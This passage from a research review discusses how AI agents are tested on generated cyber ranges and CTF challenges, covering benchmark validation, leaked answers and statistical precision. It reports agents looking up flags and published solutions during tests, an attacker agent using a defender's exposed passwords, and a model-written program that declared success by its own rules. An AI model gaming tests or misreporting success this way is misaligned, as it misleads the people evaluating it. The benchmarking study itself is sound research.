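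One reason may be that the attacks still going after the first break-in are the ones more likely to succeed. If a model refuses to attack, it usually fails at the entry machine, so the refusal doesn't affect the later rates. RangeBench counts refusals as failures, and OpenAI released Luna with safeguards against misuse. Luna also stopped early, after a median of 27 minutes and 86 tool calls, compared with at least 45 minutes and 138 tool calls for the others. Jiang and colleagues connect its low score to this limited exploration, but refusals could also have contributed.

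Agents were much less likely to complete an attack after reaching an objective when they had less information. In Jiang and colleagues' logs, Kimi K3 reached at least one objective in 46% of attacks when it received only the address and goal. It completed 15% of all attacks at that level, or about a third of those in which it reached an objective. At the highest level of information, it completed about three quarters of those in which it reached an objective. The gap in the headline figures therefore applies to an agent that already knows which flaws to exploit.

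Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the later machines are harder to exploit or the agents lose track of a long attack. Researchers could test this by starting some agents on the second machine with access already in place.

### The effect of background machines

Each chain appears in networks of four sizes, so RangeBench can measure the effect of network size while keeping the vulnerabilities and attack path the same. The extra machines run ordinary business services and are not part of the attack. The agents again had the highest level of information.

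| Visible nodes | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 | 60.8% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| About 12 | 57.3% | 42.8% | 37.6% | 25.8% |
| About 31 | 53.9% | 39.4% | 34.1% | 22.5% |
| About 50 | 50.2% | 36.0% | 30.6% | 19.2% |

Increasing the network from about 7 nodes to 50 lowered each model's success rate by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, a relative drop of a third for Luna and about a sixth for Kimi K3. The first five added nodes lowered success rates roughly as much as the next nineteen, so a test designer can't assume that difficulty rises in proportion to the number of machines.

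The larger networks increased the agents' work far more than they reduced their success. The median number of tool uses rose by 51% to 74%, and the median time by 71% to 84%. The extra work is a little surprising, because the agents already knew which services to attack and could have ignored the rest. An agent given only the entry address would have more reason to examine every machine, so extra machines might reduce its success by a larger proportion.

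The one-hour limit probably explains part of the decline. In the largest networks, the median attack took 57 minutes for Kimi K3, 60 for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. (Recorded times can exceed an hour because they include delays that don't count toward the limit.) Many of those attacks must have run out of time or come close. But Luna lost almost as many points with a median of 35 minutes, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the attacks on the largest networks with a three-hour limit would show how much of the loss comes from slowness.

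All four models did worse at every increase in network size, so the effect is likely real, though its exact magnitude is less certain. In a very cautious calculation that treats each chain as one independent unit, the researchers put a margin of ±16 points on the difference between the smallest and largest networks.

### Selection by the validating agent

RangeBench contains only networks that DeepSeek V4 Pro could solve with the guides. This removes impossible networks, but it can also remove solvable ones that were too hard for the agent. If it does, the remaining networks are easier on average than everything RangeFactory built, and a model will probably score higher on them than on all the solvable networks.

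The number of networks that pass validation depends on how many turns and how much advice the agent gets. Of the 190 fully matched networks that passed the deployment checks in the experiment above, the agent solved 89 on its first attempt. Jiang and colleagues attributed 77 of the failures to the agent and 24 to conflicts between exploits. The agent solved 14 of the 77 when given another 100 turns, and 31 when given advice about what had gone wrong. The other 46 had no identified conflict, so some of them may be solvable.

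To estimate how many solvable networks the validator had rejected, the researchers gave Kimi K3 a sample of 150 rejected networks with the same guides, tools and limits. It solved 12, or 8%. At that rate, Kimi K3 would solve about 55 of all 692 rejected networks. More could be solvable, because its failure on the other 138 in the sample doesn't prove that they are impossible. Still, the low rate suggests that most rejections weren't due to a weakness peculiar to DeepSeek.

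The guides also make the selection less restrictive. DeepSeek completed an attack on every network in RangeBench with the guides, but on only 36.2% without them, even at the highest level of information. A model can therefore validate networks that it would usually fail to solve unaided, which leaves room for stronger models to score higher.

Jiang and colleagues note that DeepSeek came third among the four models and conclude that validating the networks gave it no trivial advantage. Its rank is reassuring but can't rule out a small advantage, because DeepSeek might have scored lower on networks that another model had validated. Building a second set with Kimi K3 as the validator and comparing the scores would test this.

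*AGORA* (2026), a benchmark that tests reasoning about workplace documents, filters its tasks differently, discarding those that all three models on a panel can solve. To check whether this was unfair to the panel models, *AGORA* gave 102 of the discarded tasks to two other models. Those models solved 92% and 95% of them, compared with 59% and 50% of the remaining tasks, so the discarded tasks were easy for other models too. RangeFactory's check with Kimi K3 serves the same purpose for hard tasks, but uses only one outside model.

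*ContractBench* (2026) validates its tasks without relying on an agent's skill. It tests whether agents respect conditions such as expiry times and rate limits, and each of its 33 tasks has an author-written solution. Every solution passed on all ten random variations of its task, for a total of 330 runs. A scripted attack could validate a generated network in the same way, with more repeatable results than a language model. But a fixed script might fail if a new combination required a small change to the attack, whereas an agent can adapt. A sensible compromise would be to try the script first and give the failures to several different agents, keeping any that one of them solves.

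The rejected networks are also worth keeping to retry with stronger models. At 16.2 minutes each, retrying all 692 would take about 190 machine-hours. Any that a newer model solved would be especially useful additions to the benchmark, since they were too hard for DeepSeek even with a guide to every flaw.

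## ScenarioForge and other systems in which language models write the range

RangeFactory's 1,148 validated ranges each use one of five network templates, which a language model drafted from published designs. In other systems, the user asks for a particular network in ordinary language and a model writes its description. Models do this fluently, but they may specify a software version nobody has packaged or a firewall rule for a machine that doesn't exist.

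### From a request to a running network

Acosta, Kotal and Piplai (2026), in *ScenarioForge*, treat whatever the model writes as a proposal. Their system builds networks in CORE, an open-source network emulator, and runs the vulnerable services in Docker containers. Many of the containers come from Vulhub, a public collection of ready-made vulnerable environments that RangeFactory also used. ScenarioForge works in this order:

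1. A program picks out the exact demands in the request, such as three routers or a web server, and fixes them. The model fills in whatever the user left open.
2. The program looks up each component in a catalogue of installed software. If it finds nothing compatible, it stops and reports what is missing.
3. It works out which file, password or access each challenge step needs and which earlier step supplies it. It rejects circular dependencies.
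4. The user can inspect and edit a preview. Any edit goes through the same checks.
5. The program starts the network. It then checks that the containers are running, that the expected ports and files are there, and that the firewalls pass permitted traffic and block the rest.

The model never sends commands to the emulator or to Docker. Because the catalogue determines what can be deployed, a version the model made up can't get into the running network.

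The challenge steps can fit together much as they do in the hand-built Fudan ranges. In one published scenario, the player gets into a chat service and from there reaches a machine that supplies an Oracle wallet, a file of stored credentials. A third machine accepts the wallet file and returns the address of a fourth.

### The 226 built scenarios

Acosta and colleagues built 226 scenarios, which together use 294 Vulhub images, and all 226 passed every check. The scenarios have 5 to 27 nodes each, counting routers. Half have four challenge steps, and the longest has ten. Of the 867 steps, 457 involve a vulnerable Vulhub service. The other 410 involve files, passwords or services produced by 85 small generator programs, which the researchers wrote with AI help. Each scenario took between 74 seconds and 12 minutes to build and check with the images already downloaded.

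The perfect record is limited evidence about language models. The researchers used seeds to expand 30 specifications into 226 fixed scenarios, as a conventional generator would. AI tools helped prepare the material, but the test began after the model's work was finished.

A network can pass ScenarioForge's checks without anyone having carried out the attack. ScenarioForge has a script that can try some steps automatically, such as logging in to a generated service, but it leaves attacks on the vulnerable hosts to a human player or a separate program. Its checks are more like RangeFactory's deployment checks than its end-to-end validation, and Jiang and colleagues found no working attack for many RangeFactory networks that had passed the deployment checks. ScenarioForge's networks may do better, since many of the steps need only a file or password from an earlier machine. But ScenarioForge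 tests each access path separately, so it could miss a conflict that appears only when a player follows the whole route.

### Fifty requests, with and without the framework

A separate experiment tested the conversion of written requests into networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote 50 requests of increasing complexity, which the researchers finalized before any testing. Every request gave the number of routers and hosts. Some also asked for named services, firewalls, vulnerable software or background traffic, for a total of 160 requested features.

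GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, were both used inside ScenarioForge. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote CORE files directly, with five levels of help, each adding more instructions to those from the previous level.

| Condition | Networks built | Requested features present | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScenarioForge with Qwen3.8 | 50 of 50 | 160 of 160 | 89,680 |
| ScenarioForge with GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 of 50 | 160 of 160 | 41,437 |
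| Direct, request for a CORE file only | 4 of 50 | 88 of 160 | 5,812 |
| Direct, plus an example file | 28 of 50 | 136 of 160 | 2,808 |
| Direct, plus names of nodes and services | 38 of 50 | 139 of 160 | 2,870 |
| Direct, plus firewall terms | 38 of 50 | 146 of 160 | 3,109 |
| Direct, plus container guidance | 41 of 50 | 147 of 160 | 3,225 |

"Built" here means only that CORE constructed a network from the file, without starting any of the machines. The comparison also left out the challenge steps, deployment and live validation, so it can't show how many of the 41 directly written networks would have run.

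Acosta and colleagues started the 100 networks made with the framework, without challenge steps. On the first attempt, 46 of Qwen's 50 and 47 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 passed the live checks. One of the seven failures passed unchanged on a second run, and the other six passed after the researchers substituted software known to work on that machine. The fairest single figure for turning a request into a running network is therefore the first-attempt rate of 93%.

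The comparison also gave the framework an advantage unrelated to its catalogue. ScenarioForge could check and repair a draft, while the direct model had to get the file right without feedback. When the direct model had the most help, all nine of its failures were files that CORE rejected, so each produced an error that could have been used to fix the file. Inside the framework, the same model also used about 13 times as many tokens per request. A fairer test would give the direct model CORE's error messages and the same token budget, which might close some or all of the nine-network gap.

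### Two earlier systems and the value of feedback

*AgentCyTE* (Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier system from the same research group, suggests how much a repair loop can contribute. Three models wrote CORE files, first in a single attempt and then with feedback. With feedback, a model proposed several explanations for an error, tried a fix for each, and kept the most promising result, for up to six rounds with five possible fixes in each.

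In *ARCeR*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2025) had a language model work from documentation instead of a fixed catalogue. ARCeR searches 28 pages about CyRIS, the range-building tool that PenGym also uses, and writes a file in the format CyRIS requires. If CyRIS reports an error, the model tries again.

| | ARCeR | AgentCyTE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | description in ordinary language | request in ordinary language, with or without a network to edit |
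| What it deploys | virtual machines, through CyRIS | an emulated network in CORE, with containers |
| Test | 20 descriptions written by experts | 100 networks per model |
| Success | file accepted within three attempts | file passes a check of its structure |
| Without feedback | 4 of 20 | 17% to 28%, depending on the model |
| With feedback | 18 of 20 | 84% to 94% for entirely new networks |

Feedback accounted for most of the improvement in both systems. In AgentCyTE, it raised success on entirely new networks by 66 to 73 percentage points. ScenarioForge beat direct generation with the most help by only 18 points, although AgentCyTE's models were older and its test was different. AgentCyTE's models mostly learned about format, such as which values a traffic setting may take. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models picked up patterns from the corrections without understanding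 what the rules meant.

A correctly formatted result can still differ from what the user requested. Experts found that 5 of ARCeR's 18 accepted results did. None of the five lacked a machine, but two failed to set up something important, such as a simulated attack. So 13 of 20 were both accepted and faithful to the request. The test provides little evidence about topology, because CyRIS supports only one kind of network layout.

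### Giving up a known distribution

A language model accepts a much richer description than a random generator does. NASim users set numbers, such as how many hosts and services to create. An AgentCyTE user could ask for 30 sparsely connected machines with firewalls, heavy traffic and five remotely exploitable flaws, including one particular CVE. ARCeR can generate a scenario when the user names only the platform. A tester who wants a network like that of a hospital or a small law firm no longer has to translate that idea into settings.

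The drawback of having a language model write the networks is that nobody knows which ones it tends to write. For generators such as NASimJax and MHBench's, a reader can use the published rules to work out how often the entrance leads nowhere or how many networks must share a layout. A language model has no such published rules, and the mix of networks it writes may change with the wording of the request or the model version. The only way to learn the distribution is to generate many networks and measure them, as Skandylas and Asplund tried to do for their own generator.

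Asking a model for variety may not be enough to get it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) told models to write translation exercises on diverse topics and in diverse styles. Each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even across topics. If the same is true of generated networks, a thousand requests could produce company networks with the same few shapes.

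ScenarioForge saves each network's finished description and seed, so a later user can rebuild the network and repeat a test without calling the model. The saved files don't show what kinds of network the model would write over many more requests.

A random generator can also guarantee properties that a language model's output may lack. Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026), in *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, asked a model to write NASim files. They report that 70% were valid when the model started from a correct example and 40% when it filled in a template. (Both figures are supposed to come from 25 attempts, which can't give exactly 70%.) NASim's own generator produces valid files and ensures that the goals can be reached.

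The sample network that Kampakis and colleagues print has neither property. They say NASim requires firewall entries in both directions for every link between subnets, but four of the sample's links have none. The sample also has two goal machines, one Windows and one Linux. NASim counts a goal as reached only when the agent has administrator access to that machine, and the network's only way to gain that access works only on Windows, so the agent can't reach the Linux goal.

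A conventional learning agent failed on this network and on three of the other four that the model wrote. The researchers attribute the failures to rewards too rare for the agent to learn from, but even a perfect agent would have failed on the printed network. An attack program written by a language model reported success in all 1,000 attempts on the same network. The researchers had asked for a program that would emulate the network and report whether it had been compromised, so the program apparently used its own rules, instead of NASim's, to decide whether the attack worked. A model that writes the network should not also write the code that makes that decision.

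### Whether models favour their own networks

A model that writes a range might also tend to produce designs that it is able to attack. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a benchmark, it might use familiar software in familiar arrangements, which would give it an advantage over another company's model. This is only a hypothesis for cyber ranges, since the evidence so far comes from other kinds of test.

Xu and colleagues found that when three leading models each wrote and graded a translation test, every model ranked itself first on average. The bias was smaller when independent software did the grading. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written tests with human-written ones in mathematics and language understanding. Models generally did better on their own tests, but about 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding came from wrong answer keys. A model that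 made a mistake in the key tended to repeat it when taking the test.

A range with a hidden marker file or another independent check has no answer key of this kind, so the largest source of bias would mostly disappear. The choice of problems and the model's style of presenting them would remain. These accounted for the other 33% and 20% of the bias in Yuan and colleagues' analysis. The advantage in a range may therefore be modest, but it could still matter when two models have similar scores.

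The ScenarioForge comparison can't test this hypothesis, even though GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requests, because both models scored 100% inside the framework and neither was attacking anything. In a direct test, two models would each write 50 networks from the same catalogue, then both would attack all 100. If each did relatively better on its own networks, that would support the hypothesis. Until someone runs such a test, it would be prudent to use several author models and report the scores on each one's networks separately.

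### Missing details in threat data

A range would be more convincing if it were based on a real attack rather than a model's idea of a company, but public threat data rarely contains enough detail for this. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether AI defenders still work in a new environment. It reports that most software entries in public threat data have no version, so a program can't derive the target network without an analyst.

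That statement rests on a measurement in *AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), which examined the machine-readable form of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Of the catalogue's 784 software entries for company networks, 97.6% had no version. These entries describe the malware and tools that attackers use, not the software their victims were running, so other results bear more directly on building a range. Only 5 of 52 documented attack campaigns named a CVE. When the researchers drew up test environments for 20 campaigns, the catalogue supported 34 of the 139 elements, an analyst had to supply 82, including all of the topology, and the researchers' software filled in the other 23 from incomplete clues.

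Even a well-documented campaign has gaps in its record. The catalogue lists four CVEs for a series of attacks on Microsoft SharePoint, but not the exact product version or the layout of the victims' networks. The study covered only the structured catalogue, so the original written reports may contain more detail, which a language model could help extract. The model would have to guess any details the reports omit.

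Guesses of this kind can be useful if the range's author labels them. Barbieri and colleagues swapped in a different remote-login server and a different web server, and the same attack steps worked each time. Several networks can therefore fit the same evidence, and a generator could vary the undocumented parts to produce a family of tests. But a model's guess about a victim's network can look as authoritative as a documented fact, so a range based on a real attack should come with a record of which parts the evidence supports and which parts an analyst or a model made up.

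## What new instances do about leaked answers and small samples

Testers can easily generate new networks to replace those whose solutions have leaked, or to test each model on many more networks. How much this helps depends on how much the new networks differ from the old ones.

### Three kinds of prior knowledge

A model may already know a particular network and its solution. It may also know regularities shared by every network from the same generator, or components such as programs with published flaws.

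| What the model knows | Example | Does a new seed remove it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance and its solution | the published route through a practice network | yes | a new seed |
| The generator's regularities | in NASimEmu, sensitive data is only on hosts that run MySQL | no | networks from a different generator |
| The components | how to exploit a known flaw in Apache Struts | no | flaws that became public after the model's training |

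New instances help with leaked answers only if the generator can produce many different networks. StochNASim has only two subnet layouts at the sizes its developers tested, so a new seed often gives a layout the agent has already seen.

*The MAL Simulator* (2026) uses a classification of tests from reinforcement learning. Singleton testing uses the same problem the agent trained on, in-distribution testing uses new problems from the same source, and out-of-distribution testing uses problems from elsewhere. Testing on a network generated from a new seed is only in-distribution testing. The paper also describes 30 network models of 105 to 165 components each, all made by selecting hosts from one larger network. An agent could do well on all 30 by learning features peculiar to that network.

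A test can be sound even if the model already knows the components. Real intruders use published exploits, so a tester measuring how dangerous a model is should let it use them too, but one measuring whether it can find new weaknesses should not. Jiang and colleagues report that the vulnerabilities in RangeFactory's containers became public between 2010 and 2026, so a tester could report separate scores for those published before and after a model's training data ends.

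An agent can also find answers during the test. In one experiment with AI defenders, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the attacker and the defender on the same host. The attacker found the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, and used them to get around the defences. Changing the seed could not have fixed this. The researchers fixed it by moving the two agents to separate machines.

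### Old challenges and live contests

Some of the most direct evidence of leaked answers comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players exploit deliberate flaws to collect flags. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested the same agents on 180 public challenges from 2017 to 2023 and on five live contests in 2025, whose solutions were not yet public. The agents, which used three language models from 2024 and 2025, solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones.

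Leaked answers may not explain the whole gap, because the new challenges may have been harder. The contests' public ratings suggest similar difficulty, but Lee and colleagues consider these ratings too coarse to settle the question. When they told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about a challenge, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. But an instruction can't erase what a model has learned, and it may also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge of security.

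Looking up answers is easier to prove. One agent's success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1% when the researchers gave it a web search tool. The logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a published solution. In one case, the agent installed a software package that came with every flag in the benchmark.

*AICrypto* (2025), a cryptography benchmark, found no sign that published solutions helped models. Of its 150 capture-the-flag challenges, 85 have official solutions online, and models tended to do worse on those than on the other 65. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the two groups may differ in difficulty.

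### Rewriting a challenge without changing its solution

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, avoid this problem by comparing each challenge with altered versions of itself. Their program, Evolve-CTF, rewrites a challenge's Python code so that it looks different but behaves the same. It can make three kinds of change:

- It can rename every variable, function and class.
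- It can insert useless loops, conditions, functions or comments, or a mixture of all four.
- It can run the code through an obfuscator, a tool that makes programs hard to read by encrypting their text and compressing the code.

Renaming is optional, there are six choices for insertion (including none), and the obfuscator is optional too. That gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions of each challenge, counting the original. The researchers call these a family. The program runs a known solution on each version to confirm that the solution still works.

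The experiment used 16 challenges from two public benchmarks. The researchers picked ones that strong models could already solve, because making an unsolved challenge harder would show nothing. They tested 13 model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each configuration ran five times on every version of each challenge, for a total of 24,960 runs, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per run.

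| Version of the challenge | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator, alone or with other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

Renaming made almost no difference to the models' scores, so they probably did not rely on recognising familiar names. The test could still miss some kinds of memory, because Evolve-CTF leaves the task description and the flag unchanged. A model that remembered a flag could submit it for any version without reading the code. The low scores on obfuscated versions suggest that this rarely happened, unless the models needed readable code to recognise the challenge.

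The larger drops probably have little to do with leaked answers. The model ran out of tokens in 97.9% of failures and used up its attempts on wrong flags in only 1.1%. With all four additions, the models had to search through far more code and made almost twice as many tool calls as on the originals, so the fall from 98% to 64% is mostly due to extra work under a fixed budget. A larger budget, or the stronger models of late 2026, might reverse much of the fall. A tester who looked only at the scores could mistake it for the effect of removing a memorised answer.

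The families also showed that three of the 16 challenges are too easy to be useful. These three only require running a supplied program, and nearly every model solved every version. They contribute about 19 percentage points to each row of the table. Without them, the models solved only about 5% to 12% of the obfuscated versions.

Honarvar and colleagues used single Python programs, so their results don't transfer directly to networks. But a tester can build families of networks the same way, by keeping the vulnerable machines and the attack path and changing the addresses, host names or background machines. RangeBench already varies the background machines this way within its groups of four networks.

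### Changing the addresses in a network

In the nearest equivalent to renaming variables, Ondřej and colleagues changed only a network's addresses. Agents trained on five versions of a simulated network with 11 hosts, then attacked a sixth.

One conventional learning agent won every time on the five training versions and never on the sixth. It had tied its strategy to specific addresses. An agent that chose actions at random won 6% of the time on the sixth version, and one that prompted the language model gpt-oss-120b, without training on these networks, won 95.1% of the time. Another agent combined a language model with small classifiers trained on records of earlier attacks. It won 52.2% of the time on a familiar version and 51.6% on the sixth.

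New addresses are therefore very difficult for some small trained agents but apparently easy for language models. The experiment doesn't show how a language model would perform if it had already read a solution to the network. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the same language-model agents on both networks with published solutions and newly generated networks of similar difficulty. MHBench's hand-designed and generated networks don't provide this comparison because both were new when its developers tested them.

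Such a study could start with a public practice network like Dante. Researchers would generate 20 new networks with the same flaws and equally long attack paths, then test models trained before and after Dante's solutions appeared online. If the later models improved more on Dante than on the new networks, leaked answers would be the likely reason. Comparing the two improvements would cancel out any constant difference in difficulty between Dante and the new networks.

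### NetArena's newly generated tasks

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates new tasks for every evaluation. The tasks involve operating networks rather than attacking them: planning capacity in a data centre, repairing broken routes, and correcting the rules that control traffic between parts of an online shop.

For a repair task, the program starts with a working network, adds random faults without revealing them, and describes the symptoms to the agent. A solution must exist, because the network worked before the program broke it. For a planning task, the program picks a series of changes, applies them, and uses the result as the correct answer. It then describes that result in words. Emulators check whether the agent's actions work and whether they cause new problems, such as cutting a healthy connection.

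This supply of tasks made comparisons between agents more precise. With 100 to 150 tasks per application, the confidence intervals of some agents overlapped by as much as 85%. With thousands of tasks, the overlap disappeared. Zhou and colleagues calculate the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a success rate, as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

where *p* is the success rate and *N* is the number of tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 tasks and 0.7 for 5,000.

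The formula treats every task as independent, although the planning tasks all concern one data-centre design and draw on 12 types of action. The narrow intervals therefore indicate how an agent would do on more tasks from this generator, but not how it would do in a differently organised data centre.

The small sets also appear to have been less representative than the formula implies. Average correctness was 38% on the small sets but 24% overall. If the small sets were random samples of independent tasks, their average would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance would almost never produce a 14-point gap. The small sets probably had an easier mix of tasks.

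A developer with access to a task generator can train a model to excel at its tasks without ever seeing the ones in the test, and the model's score is then weak evidence of how it would do on problems from elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues rate NetArena's risk of contamination as low because its tasks are new each time, but their own training experiment shows that new tasks don't prevent this. They trained versions of a small Qwen model on generated planning tasks. A version trained on 600 tasks of medium difficulty solved all the medium tasks in the test but failed on the hard ones. Another, trained on 2,000 tasks of all levels, scored above 96% at every level, while none of the five larger, general-purpose agents in the main experiments reached 60%.

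### Effective sample size

If a model's true success rate is 50%, a test on eight independent ranges has a standard error of √(0.25/8), or about 18 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly 35 points either way, so the test could barely distinguish a model that solves a quarter of all ranges from one that solves three quarters. Liu and colleagues' Fudan benchmark has eight ranges. Scoring several targets in each range helps, but outcomes for targets in the same range tend to be correlated.

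Generated networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because many of them share an attack path or a template. Survey statisticians handle such groups with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of networks, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0, grouping has no effect. If ρ is 1, every network in a group gives the same result, so each group counts as one network.

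RangeBench has 1,148 networks in 287 groups of four, and each group shares an attack chain. Suppose the correlation within a group is 0.9, which is plausible because only the background machines differ. The effective sample is then 1,148 / (1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 310. The networks also fall into five template groups of about 230. A correlation of only 0.05 within those would reduce the effective sample to about 92. All the correlations in this table are assumptions, not measurements:

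| Grouping | Assumed correlation | Effective sample | Standard error at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,148 | 1.5 points |
| 287 attack chains | 0.9 | 310 | 2.8 points |
| 5 templates | 0.01 | 349 | 2.7 points |
| 5 templates | 0.05 | 92 | 5.2 points |
| 5 templates | 0.2 | 25 | 10.1 points |

Even a small correlation within templates greatly reduces the effective sample when each template produces many networks. Generating more networks from the same templates hardly helps, because the effective sample cannot exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation. With five templates and a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 100, even for a million networks. Generating the 1,148 networks from 50 templates instead of five would raise the effective sample from 92 to about 547.

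Both kinds of grouping apply at once. If networks with the same chain have a correlation of 0.9 and other networks from the same template have a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is about 77.

For claims about networks built from these five templates, the template groups don't matter, so 310 is the better estimate. Claims about company networks in general need to account for the groups, and even 77 may be too high for them, because nobody picked the five templates at random from real companies.

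Honarvar and colleagues' results show the same effect. Each single-version row in their table is based on 1,040 runs, but these cover only 16 challenges and 13 model configurations. Their 90% interval for the version with all four additions is 58.9% to 69.2%, which is about as wide as 235 independent runs would give.

Comparisons between two models are usually more precise than either model's score if both attack the same networks. An unusually hard network tends to lower both scores, so much of the error cancels out.

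Researchers could replace the assumed correlations with estimates from RangeFactory's records of 5,541 attacks, each labelled with how far it got. But Jiang and colleagues suggest training future agents on these records, which include a successful attack on every network in RangeBench, so a model trained on them would have seen the solution to the whole benchmark.

### Secret seeds, secret generators and renewal

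A tester who wants to keep solutions from developers can publish the generator but hide the seeds, hide both, or replace the networks regularly.

| Option | What it protects | Cost for reproducibility | Cost for comparison over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public generator, secret seeds | the test networks | others can't rebuild the exact networks until the tester releases the seeds | low until the seeds or networks leak |
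| Secret generator | the test networks and the generator's regularities | others can't check the rules or repeat the test | low until something leaks |
| Periodic renewal | the next set of networks | low if the tester publishes each old set | high, because each set may differ in difficulty |

Publishing the generator but keeping the seeds secret is probably the best starting point for most benchmarks. Outsiders can read the generator's rules, look for mistakes and run similar tests. The seeds must be hard to guess. If the generator accepts only 10,000 seeds, a developer can produce every possible network and train on all of them. If the tester publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the seeds before the test and the seeds themselves afterwards, anyone can confirm that the tester didn't swap them to favour a particular model.

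Test networks are harder to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's own servers, because everything the agent learns about a network passes through those servers. After such a test, the tester must either retire the networks or trust the developer not to keep or use the records.

Keeping the generator secret makes it harder to train for the test, but it also hides mistakes. Because NASimEmu's rules are public, outsiders can work out that some of its Windows goals are unreachable. In a secret generator, the same mistake might go unnoticed for years and make every model look weaker. Outsiders also can't repeat Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments on the commercial exercises, because the scenarios are confidential.

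Using new networks each year limits the damage from any leak but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Suppose a tester uses 100 independent networks each year and a model's true success rate stays at 50%. The difference between two years' scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so an apparent change of up to 14 points could easily be due to chance. Live contests also limit the time for running agents, so Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals.

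The usual remedy is to run some older models on the new networks, which shows whether the new set is harder. But companies withdraw old models, which is why Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of a follow-up experiment. Open-weight models are safer because a tester can keep a copy. Reusing a small secret set of networks each year would be a second check.

A benchmark can combine these methods. It could publish its main generator but keep the seeds secret (as MHBench's planned held-out tests could) until each round ends. A smaller set from a separate, secret generator would help detect overfitting. If a new model improved much more on the main set than on the secret one, its developer may have trained it on the public generator. Each round should also include some recently published flaws, since new seeds alone would keep testing the same exploits.
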